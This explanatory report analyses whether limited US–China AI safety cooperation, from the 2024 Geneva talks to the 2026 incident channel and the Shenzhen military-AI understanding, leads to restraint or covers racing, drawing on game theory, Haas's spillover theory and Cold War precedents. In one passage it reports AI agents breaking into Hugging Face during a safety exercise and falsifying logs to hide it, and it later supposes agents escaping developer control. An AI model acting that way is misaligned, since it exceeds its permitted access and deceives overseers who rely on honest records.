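# Does limited AI safety cooperation between rivals lead to restraint or provide cover for racing?

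## The question and the four answers given to it

Rival states sometimes cooperate on the safety of a technology while racing each other to develop it. They warn each other of accidents, compare testing methods or set up an emergency hotline. The United States and the Soviet Union did this with nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and the United States and China have begun to do it with artificial intelligence (AI). People who study such cooperation disagree about where it leads. Some expect it to grow into limits on the technology itself, while others expect it to give both governments an excuse to build faster.

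On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced American chips in other countries, under a rule that took effect on the 19th, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's summary. Also on the 19th, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Bessent saw no tension between the two moves, and said a rule on human involvement has "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. If he is right, safety agreements and the race can continue together without affecting each other. Much of the disagreement is about whether that is possible.

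### Cooperation, restraint and racing

*Narrow safety cooperation* means joint work between rivals on accidents, misuse or testing that leaves each free to build more capable systems. "Narrow" refers to that freedom; the subject may be as grave as a biological attack. One example is the channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to set up in September 2026, reported in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Another is an exchange of methods for testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

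*Restraint* is a limit that a state accepts on what AI it builds, how fast it builds it or how it uses it. Examples include a ban on models with certain abilities and a slower training schedule. A limit on use alone is also restraint, but a lesser form. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that a human, never an AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, calls this step sensible but doubts that it offers a template for anything harder. The Shenzhen understanding also limits only use. If both states keep to it, they will limit what they do with AI in war, but each will still be free to train any model it likes.

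Export controls are government limits on selling advanced chips, chipmaking tools or models abroad. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) explains that the United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China to keep an edge. These controls may slow AI development in China, but they are not restraint in the sense used here, because the United States limits its rival without accepting any limit on its own systems.

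*Racing* means speeding up development because a rival might otherwise get ahead. It is hard to observe because the definition depends on motive. American and Chinese laboratories also compete with other laboratories at home, as Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) points out. A company that rushes out a model to beat a domestic competitor looks much the same from outside as one that rushes to beat a foreign one. Officials sometimes state the motive, as Bessent did when he told an audience on 8 September 2026, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

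Détente was the easing of tension between Washington and Moscow from the late 1960s to the end of the 1970s. During this period, the two governments signed arms agreements and kept modernising their arsenals. Track II dialogues are talks between experts who do not officially represent their governments. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, cites a count of 12 such dialogues on AI between China and the West. Experts continued them during the two years after May 2024, when the American and Chinese governments held no official AI dialogue.

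### The security dilemma

Scholars of international relations call it a security dilemma when one state's efforts to protect itself frighten another, which responds in kind, leaving both less safe. This can happen even when neither wants a fight. Bessent's reasoning shows how it works with AI. He argued after Shenzhen that Chinese models are dangerous and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay at the frontier, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. But when Washington protects that lead by cutting off chips, it looks to Beijing like an attempt to hold China back, and the natural defence is to catch up. Ignorance makes the dilemma worse because leaders who know nothing about the other side's testing will assume it does none, as Sheehan (2026) warns in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*.

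How far talking can help depends on what each state wants most, and a small piece of game theory makes the condition exact. Give a state's four possible outcomes the following values: R if both sides hold back, A if it races alone, B if both race, and S if it holds back alone while the rival races. Assume that holding back alone is worse than racing together, so that B is greater than S. Let p be the probability, in this state's eyes, that the rival will hold back. Holding back is then the better choice when

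pR + (1 − p)S > pA + (1 − p)B.

Suppose first that the state would rather see both sides hold back than win a race alone, so that R is greater than A. The condition becomes

p > (B − S) / [(R − A) + (B − S)].

With R = 4, A = 3, B = 2 and S = 1, the state will hold back if it thinks the probability p that its rival will hold back is above one half. If being left behind would be a disaster, say S = −2, the threshold rises to four fifths. Talks that show the rival is taking care can raise p above the threshold, because the obstacle to restraint in this case is not knowing what the rival will do.

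If the state would rather win alone, so that A is greater than R, no value of p satisfies the inequality. Evidence that the rival is holding back gives such a state no reason to stop, and if anything confirms that it could win alone. Only a change in how the state values the outcomes would help, such as a growing belief that a reckless winner would suffer from its own accident.

McGuire's view of Beijing fits this second ranking because he thinks fear of falling behind drives Chinese policy far more than fear of what terrorists might do with a model. Some of Trump's remarks about the United States fit it too. "Whoever wins SI wins," he told reporters after Shenzhen, using his administration's term for AI, super intelligence (SI). Remarks to the press are poor evidence of what a government would accept in a negotiation. Still, anyone who expects talks to calm the race has to assume that both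 governments hold the first ranking or could come to hold it.

### Four answers

The *stepping-stone claim* is that narrow safety cooperation makes later agreements on restraint more likely. Kimmel holds this view and wants a working group that begins with easy exchanges of information and "ratchets up" into technical and political cooperation. Because the claim is causal, testing it means comparing two states that cooperated with how the same two would have acted had they never done so. Years of steady exchanges that never moved from accidents to limits would count against the claim, as would a record of rivals reaching limits just as often without earlier cooperation.

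The order of events is weak evidence either way, because a single crisis can produce both the cooperation and the restraint. In 1963, Washington and Moscow signed the agreement on their hotline and then the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere but underground. Both followed the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, and McGuire credits the crisis, noting that earlier nuclear negotiations had produced nothing of substance.

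The *cover claim* is that narrow safety cooperation makes racing or cheating easier, politically or practically. A government can point to its talks when critics at home or abroad ask for limits. It may also pick up useful technology in the exchange, or build in secret while its rival relaxes. McGuire makes the American version of this claim, that Beijing treats safety dialogues as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up.

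Chinese commentators make the same charge against the United States. Kimmel mentions an opinion piece in Chinese state media that accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, quotes a post by China's state television demanding that Washington first prove that its rules also bind American companies. American critics worry about what China would take from the talks, while Chinese critics worry about rules that would restrict Chinese laboratories but not American ones. These fears are not absurd, but they are not yet evidence that cooperation provides cover for racing.

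The claim that cooperation provides cover for racing would be weaker if spending, secrecy and the pace of new models stayed level or fell once talks began, compared with periods without talks, or if officials kept defending new programmes without ever mentioning the talks. Racing that merely continues alongside talks does not establish the claim. Trump declared that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" just as the two governments announced their incident channel, but he would probably race with or without a channel. The claim holds only if leaders race harder, or meet less resistance, because the channel exists.

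A third answer is that talks are useful even if they lead to nothing further. Sheehan, at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls his version "AI safety in parallel." Each country would make its own systems safer for its own reasons, learn what it can from the other, and treat binding agreements as a bonus. The idea also has support in China. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues for practical cooperation alongside competition.

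People who hold this view never promised a treaty, so the lack of one doesn't count against it. A series of dialogues after which neither country had changed a single test or safeguard at home would count against it, as would an emergency line that nobody answered. The view also depends on the cover claim being false or the effect it describes being small. If talks prevent some accidents but hurry both sides towards more dangerous systems, the accidents prevented have to outweigh the added danger.

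The fourth answer is that talks are safe but binding agreements are not. *AI Dialogue with China*, from R Street, another Washington think tank, supports continuous dialogue but opposes any binding limit, on the ground that a state that honours the limit falls behind one that cheats. A binding agreement would be evidence against this answer if its parties could detect breaches and neither side exploited it. So would talks without a signed agreement if they leaked technology or lulled one side into complacency as badly as a treaty would.

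The answer also depends on clearly separating talk from commitment, and the Shenzhen understanding blurs the two. Bessent presents it as an agreement between two presidents, yet neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A government that took it seriously could be bound in practice without any way to check the other side, which is the situation R Street wants to avoid.

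### How all four can be partly true

These answers overlap. R Street warns that productive dialogues can drift into binding constraints, which is nearly the stepping-stone claim, except that R Street dislikes that outcome. McGuire allows that a dialogue could lay the foundation for substantive negotiations later. Kimmel grants that both governments may want to talk and do nothing, whether to look responsible or to delay binding rules.

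The stepping-stone and cover claims also concern different periods. An exchange on testing could raise the chance of a limit five years from now and meanwhile make it easier for each government to approve its next, larger system. Both claims would then be true of the same exchange. Whether it did more good than harm would depend on how much it raised the chance of a limit, how much extra building it allowed, and whether the limit came in time to matter.

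The same agreement can build trust in one part of a government and justify more weapons in another. Officials who meet their foreign counterparts several times a year learn which worries are sincere and whom to call when something goes wrong. Their colleagues in a defence ministry, who may never have attended a meeting, can tell a legislature that the two presidents have agreed to keep humans in charge, so the money for new autonomous weapons can go ahead. The first group would truthfully report that cooperation was working, while the second was building weapons faster than it could have without the agreement.

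Parts of this picture are already visible in Washington. On 30 September 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that he would set up an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd in the Epoch Times. The announcement came seven weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, so the understanding reached there cannot have prompted it. At most, the understanding could make the command easier to defend from now on, which would modestly support the cover claim.

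The Treasury is involved in both the AI talks with China and the chip restrictions. The Center for American Progress identified Bessent as the head of the American delegation to the AI dialogue planned for September. The Commerce Department developed its November chip rule at the direction of his department and the National Security Council, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that in Shenzhen he sat beside Trump with Secretary of State Marco Rubio, whose agency had also helped to draft the curbs. An official in that position may well want both the talks and the curbs. His role in the talks is evidence that Washington takes them seriously, but not that it intends to slow its AI development.

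The Chinese side has a similar gap. The two governments held only one official AI dialogue during the Biden years, in May 2024. According to McGuire, who led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under Biden, the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats, who complained about chip controls. Anything the diplomats learned about the risks could affect Chinese systems only if they passed it on to the developers.

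## What the United States and China have agreed on AI since 2024

### Geneva and the nuclear statement

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The White House's National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side, which included Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. China's foreign ministry gave the lead to its department for North America and Oceania rather than its arms control department, which handles negotiations on global AI governance. Geopolitechs, a newsletter, concluded that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as part of its relations with Washington, while Washington saw it as a professional exchange about risk. The Chinese team also included officials from the science and industry ministries, the planning commission and the internet regulator, so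 McGuire's memory of experts facing diplomats describes the team's leaders better than its full membership.

The talks stalled because the two sides disagreed about what the problem was. American officials raised the misuse of AI, particularly by China. Chinese officials objected to US restrictions on their AI industry. Outside experts disagreed just as much, according to Geopolitechs. Americans asked whether China took seriously the danger that advanced models could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Some Chinese experts thought their country was already ahead on regulation, because its companies had legal duties on watermarking, training data and safety evaluation, while American companies had made only voluntary commitments.

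The delegations agreed that AI brings opportunities and risks, that it needs global governance and that they should keep talking. They set no limits on the AI systems either country could train, sell or deploy, and the American chip controls stayed in place.

In November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi issued their statement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. A May 2026 newsletter article, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, attributes this agreement to the Geneva talks. That may be right, but Geopolitechs saw no concrete result in Geneva, and neither account explains how the talks might have led to the statement.

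The statement covers only one decision, so each country can still put AI into the systems that warn of an attack, advise commanders or carry their orders. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing thinks a total ban on AI in those systems is unrealistic. He wants the two governments to agree on red lines and detailed controls, then bring in Britain, France and Russia. The statement also doesn't limit the building of more capable models, including military ones.

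### Two years without official talks

Geopolitechs expected a second round of talks, but none followed for two years. When Trump and Xi met during that time, in October 2025, Trump suspended tariffs of more than 100 per cent on Chinese goods and Xi backed away from cutting off supplies of rare earths, according to Japan Today's *Trump says Xi is 'all business' as talks resume after Taiwan warning*. Their deal on trade did not restart the talks on AI.

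At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the U.S. and Chinese governments to revive their official dialogue on AI. A month later in Munich, Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI.

In April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced a powerful model, Claude Mythos. On 13 May, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited the model as an example of how quickly general-purpose AI was advancing. It also argued that only China and the United States could lead other countries towards an effective system of AI governance. Bessent said in May that new talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", a term that covers terrorists and criminals.

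Mythos may well have made the danger more concrete for both governments, but the evidence is circumstantial. Zhao and Fu had made their appeals before April, and Trump had plenty of other business in China. Nothing the two governments had agreed by then would have stopped a company in either country from building a model like Mythos.

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue*. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths but does not mention AI. Yet Bessent called the planned talks on "AI protocols" one of the trip's three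 most important achievements.

The two governments had not yet settled what the talks would cover. Bessent wanted to keep models away from non-state actors, which would restrict who else could get them but leave both governments free to build their own. Before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, spoke of a "race to the top" on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off. Taken literally, that comparison would mean developers checking their own systems first, but the Chinese announcement did not require this.

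The summit also did not settle the dispute over chips. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said export controls on semiconductors were not a major topic of discussion, Japan Today reported. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the American chipmaker Nvidia, had joined the trip at the last minute, but a breakthrough on selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China still looked far away.

Bessent expected the AI talks to begin within four to eight weeks. They began after about eighteen.

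### The September dialogue and incident channel

On 8 September, less than two weeks before the talks, Bessent said that the United States could not pause because China would not. This ruled out pausing alone. Because his reason was a prediction about China, it did not strictly rule out a pause that both countries accepted and could check, but no such pause followed.

Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng lead their countries' trade negotiations and set up the AI dialogue as part of those talks. Their teams met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September and held a first session on AI, according to a statement by China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence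 dialogue and incident channel*. American officials announced plans for the incident line before the presidents met, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) in *Before the first AI crisis*.

The presidents' agreement came at the end of Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September. The White House published its version late on the 25th, and China's State Council published its own on the 26th. Each version covers the dialogue and the channel in three sentences, and the wording nearly matches. Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints the American text, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions.

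In each version, the two countries will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and establish a communication channel for incidents. The most visible difference is that, according to the White House, the presidents agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The timing of the next exchange also differs slightly. The White House promised it "by November 2026", the State Council "in November", and the commerce ministry by the end of that month.

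Press accounts also differ on whether the dialogue had begun before November. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* calls the November talks the first round and attributes that description to the American administration. The commerce ministry's account of a first session in September is more convincing, because the White House itself wrote of the "next" exchange.

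Neither government said what would count as an incident. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Three days after the state visit, Guo said China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). The two governments had therefore agreed to talk but disagreed about what the talks should lead to.

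Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for a channel to work, each government would first need to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on when to notify each other and assign technical staff.

Triolo suggested that one trigger might be an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, breaking into websites in the other country. In an earlier case, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's threshold, an intrusion that harmed nobody might never be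 raised with the other government.

The September agreement placed no limit on AI development in either country. According to the White House fact sheet, Trump pressed Xi for arms control negotiations that would include Russia, but the passage on AI mentions no similar request. CBS News reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

### November 2026

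On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". This went further than the September texts, which promised only an exchange of views, but it was only his expectation. He added that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

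Chinese experts had already shown interest in such an exchange. In May, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai listed methods for evaluating models among the things the two countries could share. She said the exchange would have to run both ways, because China would not accept a framework that the United States alone had defined. Even if the countries compared methods, each could still release any model, whatever the tests found.

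Six days after Bessent's speech and three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department issued its rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Renting lets a company train a model without importing hardware. Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's H200 with a licence, and Bessent said it remained the most advanced chip they could buy. He said they were ordering few of them while China tried to build its own chip industry, which he called "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne.

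Washington had other reasons to issue the rule that month, so the timing alone does not show that it was a message about the talks. Huang had just resigned from Nvidia over an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, and the alleged smuggling of top chips to China was under scrutiny. Bessent had also publicly disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions. Still, the AI dialogue had not protected China from tighter controls.

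Trump and Xi talked for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump's remarks at the summit about super intelligence: "we have to watch it. We have to be careful." The quoted remarks include no proposal to limit it. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

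The understanding on military AI became public the next day, when Bessent described it on CNBC. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and that no major operation should begin without a human. A drone that picks its own target during a small skirmish would violate the first description but might be allowed under the second.

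No written statement released after the talks includes the understanding, according to VOA. That would cover both the Chinese readout and any White House statement, so the wording in press reports comes from Bessent alone. Xi may well have agreed to something like it. Financial Express' *US-China talks* reported that at the White House on 24 September he had publicly said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. But he was speaking about AI in general, and a state can endorse that principle without accepting a rule for its weapons.

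Even a clear rule might change little if the human merely approves what a machine recommends. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. He fears commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on the machine's advice unless their governments define which decisions humans must make.

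### The November deadline and the Miami summit

It is unconfirmed whether the dialogue session due by the end of November took place. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but that was not a working session between the teams that Bessent and He lead. Neither Reuters' report of Bessent's interview nor VOA's article on the military understanding mentions such a session. By contrast, China's commerce ministry gave a date, 13 November, for the first meeting of the Board of Trade, which the two countries created to negotiate tariff cuts.

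Experts told VOA beforehand that the session would be a success if the two sides merely exchanged information on recent incidents, their safety practices and how they assessed the risks.

No one has confirmed that the incident channel is working either. Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* described it as still an idea that the presidents hoped to bring closer to completion. Stephen Wu, who runs an investment fund, said in the same article that the real questions were how the text would define an incident and "who sits at each end". Neither government had answered them in September, and Bessent did not settle them in his interview after Shenzhen.

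Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December in Miami, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies. AsiaOne lists the tariff cuts and the fate of the trade truce, which runs until 10 January 2027, as topics for their meeting, but not AI. The presidents could still add it. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, as Stan noted, so any new step would probably come from the two presidents rather than from the group.

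The table sets out what the two governments have undertaken together. It omits the chip rule, which the United States imposed by itself.

| Date | Undertaking | Written or oral | Checkable? | Limit on capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Keep talking about AI after Geneva | Public statements by each side | Yes; no second round followed for two years | None |
| November 2024 | Keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Public statement, not a treaty | No agreed means of checking | None; limits use |
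| May 2026 | Start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI | Announced by China; absent from the White House fact sheet | Yes; China reported a first session in September | None |
| September 2026 | Hold the next exchange by or in November | Written, in separate texts | Yes; no confirmation that it took place | None |
| September 2026 | Set up a channel for AI incidents | Written, in separate texts | Partly; "incident" has no definition, and no confirmation that the channel works | None |
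| November 2026 | Exchange methods for testing models before release | Oral; an American expectation in Bessent's speech | Not yet; no terms published | None |
| November 2026 | Keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Oral, as Bessent described it | No agreed means of checking; scope unclear | None; limits use |

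## How technical cooperation is supposed to grow into political restraint

A state that would rather win a race alone than see both sides stop has no reason to hold back, even if it is sure its rival would. Anyone who expects safety talks to lead to limits must explain how that preference could change. The best-known explanation comes from scholars who studied labour standards, coal and steel.

### Mitrany and Haas

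David Mitrany, a Romanian-born British scholar, published *A Working Peace System* in 1943, while the Allies were planning for peace. He proposed a separate international body for each practical job, such as shipping or aviation, with only the powers that the job required. He distrusted schemes for world government, and he expected regional federations to become larger versions of the rival states they replaced. His approach is called functionalism. In Schmitter's summary (*Neo-Neo-Functionalism*, 2002), experts would solve more and more problems across borders, and the people who benefited would gradually transfer their loyalty from their governments to the new bodies. Mitrany's ideas influenced the planning of the United Nations' specialised agencies, according to *David Mitrany (1888–1975)* (1998), an appreciation of his life.

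A government seems unlikely to let experts take over something it cares about. *Que reste-t-il du fonctionnalisme international?*, a French reassessment of Mitrany, argues that his arguments suggest experts can settle political conflicts by debate. Engineers could not have settled the dispute that stalled the 2024 Geneva talks, for example.

Ernst Haas, a political scientist at Berkeley, kept Mitrany's idea of small practical steps but argued that politics drives them. He developed this theory, neofunctionalism, in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), a study of the European Coal and Steel Community, and applied it to the International Labour Organization in *Beyond the Nation-State* (1964). Haas looked to officials, business associations, trade unions and the ambitious staff of the new institutions, rather than to popular support as Mitrany had (Niemann and Schmitter, *Neofunctionalism*, 2009).

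Haas assumed that people pursue their own interests, according to *Transformations in World Politics*, an account of his work by former students and colleagues (Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues, 2005). But he denied that a country has one fixed interest, and thought that people who fail to get what they want may reconsider their goals.

### Spillover, step by step

Spillover happens when cooperation on one technical task expands to other tasks and then to political commitments. Haas's main example began in 1952, when France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg created a common market for coal and steel.

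The shared task soon ran into problems outside its scope. A common market in steel created pressure for a common transport policy, because removing tariffs on steel achieves little if railways charge more to carry foreign steel. Companies and unions that gained from the market began to organise across borders and ask for common rules in related industries. National officials met often and grew used to looking for joint solutions. The Community's executive, the High Authority, helped governments trade a concession in one field for a gain in another.

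The six governments then transferred more authority. By 1958 they had set up the European Economic Community, which covered trade generally, and Euratom, which covered nuclear energy. Haas traced Euratom partly to the coal and steel body's failure to resolve a fuel crisis. This sequence required only that each group want more from the arrangement than its existing powers could deliver, not that anyone want a united Europe.

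Haas set out his conditions for spillover in his part of *International Integration*, a 1960s encyclopedia article he wrote with Hanreider and colleagues. The task should be specific, closely related to economic welfare and impossible to complete without new powers. Common road signs are specific enough, but too trivial to cause spillover. The countries should have similar power and institutions, and their elites must expect compatible benefits, though they need not agree on ultimate aims. The elites must also be open to new members and ideas. Haas wrote that totalitarian elites do not qualify, and that joint work on defence spills over less readily than a common market.

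Haas thought the process was fragile even under good conditions. People who notice that cooperation has taken them further than they intended may decide they like the result, or they may conclude that the first step was a mistake. He saw little reason to think the second reaction was less likely.

This is awkward for anyone who promotes a safety dialogue as the first step toward broader commitments. European governments took on some of their commitments without planning to, whereas American and Chinese officials can read in advance where their talks are supposed to lead. Kratsios has already warned against one such outcome. Officials who fear where the talks could end have a reason to refuse them, or to make sure they lead to nothing further.

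### Haas's retreat and Schmitter's other outcomes

In *The Uniting of Europe*, Haas treated spillover as more or less automatic. Then in 1965 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, withdrew his ministers from the Community's meetings and paralysed it for months. Growth slowed in the 1970s, and governments became less willing to look for joint solutions. Haas admitted that he had neglected the world outside Europe, and in 1975 he published *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory*. European integration later picked up again, other scholars revised the theory, and in an introduction published in 2004 Haas called the theory "no longer obsolescent".

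Philippe Schmitter, a former student of Haas, had already proposed a more modest version in 1970, arguing that cooperation normally ends in *encapsulation*. States create an organisation that does its job, but they keep it from taking on new tasks or changing how they treat each other. Hundreds of such bodies exist. Spillover happens only in exceptional conditions, and Schmitter described several other outcomes. The examples in the last column apply his categories to the US–China channel for AI incidents.

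| Outcome | What the states do | An example with the incident channel |
|---|---|---|
| Encapsulation | Keep the body running within its original limits | Officials exchange warnings for ten years and discuss nothing else |
| Spillover | Give it more tasks and more authority | The channel grows into a joint body that can require safety tests |
| Spill-around | Create separate bodies for other tasks, with little authority | New working groups on biosecurity and military AI, none able to bind anyone |
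| Build-up | Give it more authority over the same task | Both governments let it investigate incidents |
| Muddle-about | Try to keep cooperating without changing the institution | Meetings continue although the warnings arrive too late |
| Spill-back | Withdraw from earlier commitments | One government stops answering |

Schmitter hypothesized that states satisfied with cooperation tend to leave it alone, somewhat dissatisfied states may push it into new areas, and very dissatisfied states withdraw. An incident channel that works well might therefore never lead to cooperation in other areas, while a disappointing one might if both governments blamed its narrow scope rather than each other.

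### Coal, armies and Antarctica

Haas's claim about defence was tested in his own time. In October 1950, the French prime minister, René Pleven, proposed a European army that would include German soldiers. The six members of the Coal and Steel Community signed a treaty for a European Defence Community in May 1952 and planned a political community to go with it. In August 1954, the French National Assembly refused to approve the treaty, and both projects collapsed.

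The comparison is unusually clean, though not perfect, because the same countries attempted both kinds of cooperation within a few years. Stalin had died and the Korean War had ended before the vote, so a European army seemed less urgent than when Pleven proposed it. Still, cooperation on steel did not lead the six to a common defence, and their next successful steps were economic.

In October 1954, West Germany promised not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory in return for being allowed to rearm and join NATO. Years of working together on steel may have made the French less nervous, but the governments reached that limit by bargaining directly over arms.

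Antarctica is a better case for the stepping-stone claim because it involved the two Cold War rivals. During the International Geophysical Year (July 1957 to December 1958), scientists from 67 countries coordinated their observations of the Earth. Twelve countries took part in the Antarctic research, including the United States and the Soviet Union. Seven of them claimed territory there, and the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlapped. The participants had agreed informally that research would not strengthen or weaken any country's claim.

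The arrangement soon raised the question of what would happen when the year ended and the Soviet stations stayed, which scientists could not answer. In May 1958, President Dwight Eisenhower invited the other 11 governments to negotiate a treaty, which all 12 signed on 1 December 1959. It bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions in Antarctica, and freezes the territorial disputes. Each of the 12 may send observers to inspect any station at any time.

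The Antarctic Treaty is good evidence that scientific cooperation can help rivals agree to keep weapons out of a place where they have little use for them. It is much weaker evidence that they would stop building something they badly want, mainly because neither superpower had an Antarctic arsenal to give up. The treaty does look very much like spillover from a shared scientific task to a checkable limit, but Chile had suggested a freeze on claims in 1948, well before the scientific programme, so that idea did not come from the scientists' cooperation.

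The same scientific year also intensified the missile and space race. Both superpowers had promised to launch satellites for it, and the Soviet Union's Sputnik, launched in October 1957, alarmed Americans and spurred a larger US missile and space effort. American planners had hoped since 1955 that a scientific satellite would establish the right to fly satellites over other countries, which they wanted for spying. The scientific programme that helped to demilitarise Antarctica therefore also gave political cover to military work in space.

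### Which conditions hold between rivals

The United States and China meet some of Haas's conditions. Running an incident channel is a specific task, and both governments have reason to fear terrorists with powerful models. The two countries are also far closer in AI capability than most pairs of countries.

Other conditions are not met either. China's ruling party does not allow companies or unions to campaign independently for a different foreign policy. In the United States, chipmakers are among the companies with the most obvious stake in better relations, because they would profit from selling more hardware to China. Their lobbying could improve relations but also speed up Chinese AI development. Haas's steelmakers wanted more integration because it made them money, but few companies would make money from a limit on AI.

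The European case also differs on security. Schmitter points out that another organisation handled Western Europe's external security, which left the six free to negotiate over tariffs. For the United States and China, AI is itself part of the security problem.

Game theory shows what spillover would have to achieve. Let R again be the value to a state of both sides holding back, and A the value of racing alone. Suppose A is greater than R, so the state would rather win. Now add a benefit from cooperation, worth c. If the state receives c only when both sides hold back, it will come to prefer mutual restraint once

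R + c > A.

With R = 3 and A = 4, the state will hold back only if c is greater than 1 and it thinks its rival is likely enough to hold back too. For example, if racing together is worth 2, holding back alone is worth 1 and c is 2, the state must think the probability that its rival will hold back is above one half.

Narrow safety cooperation, however, leaves each side free to race. A government that values its incident channel can go on using it while building larger models, so it receives c whether or not it holds back. The benefit then appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out:

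R + c > A + c

is true only if R was already greater than A. A useful channel can therefore leave the preference for winning exactly where it was. Cooperation changes the calculation only if the benefit would shrink or disappear without restraint, or if the experience changes what leaders think winning is worth.

The first possibility is close to Haas's definition of spillover, in which the original aim becomes impossible to achieve without further steps. Suppose the two governments warn each other whenever an AI agent escapes its developer's control. To do so reliably, they must agree on what counts as an escape and require companies to report it. If agents keep escaping faster than anyone can respond, the warnings stop being useful, and both governments may decide to stop companies from deploying agents of that kind. Accidents could plausibly lead to limits in this way, but each government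 could also respond by strengthening its own defences, which would let it continue to race.

### Experts instead of agencies

Other research examines the second possibility, a change in what leaders want. Emanuel Adler's 1992 article on nuclear arms control concerns an *epistemic community*, a network of experts who share beliefs about how a problem works and what would solve it. In the late 1950s, American scientists and strategists developed the idea that two enemies could make war less likely by limiting certain weapons together. Some of them joined or advised the Kennedy administration, and they also pressed their ideas on Soviet colleagues.

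One of the ideas was that missile defences could make both sides less safe. If one country could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would build more missiles to get through. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) describes how American scientists made this case to Soviet scientists during the 1960s. They did so at the Pugwash conferences, which had brought together scientists from both blocs since 1957, and in smaller meetings. The Americans at Pugwash spoke only for themselves, unlike the experts governments used officially, as at the 1958 Conference of Experts on detecting nuclear tests.

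Persuading the Soviet leadership took time. When Premier Alexei Kosygin met President Lyndon Johnson at Glassboro, New Jersey, in 1967, he defended missile defences as a way of saving lives. In 1972 the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two missile defence sites. The treaty restrained a technology that both were building, so it bears more directly on AI than Antarctica does.

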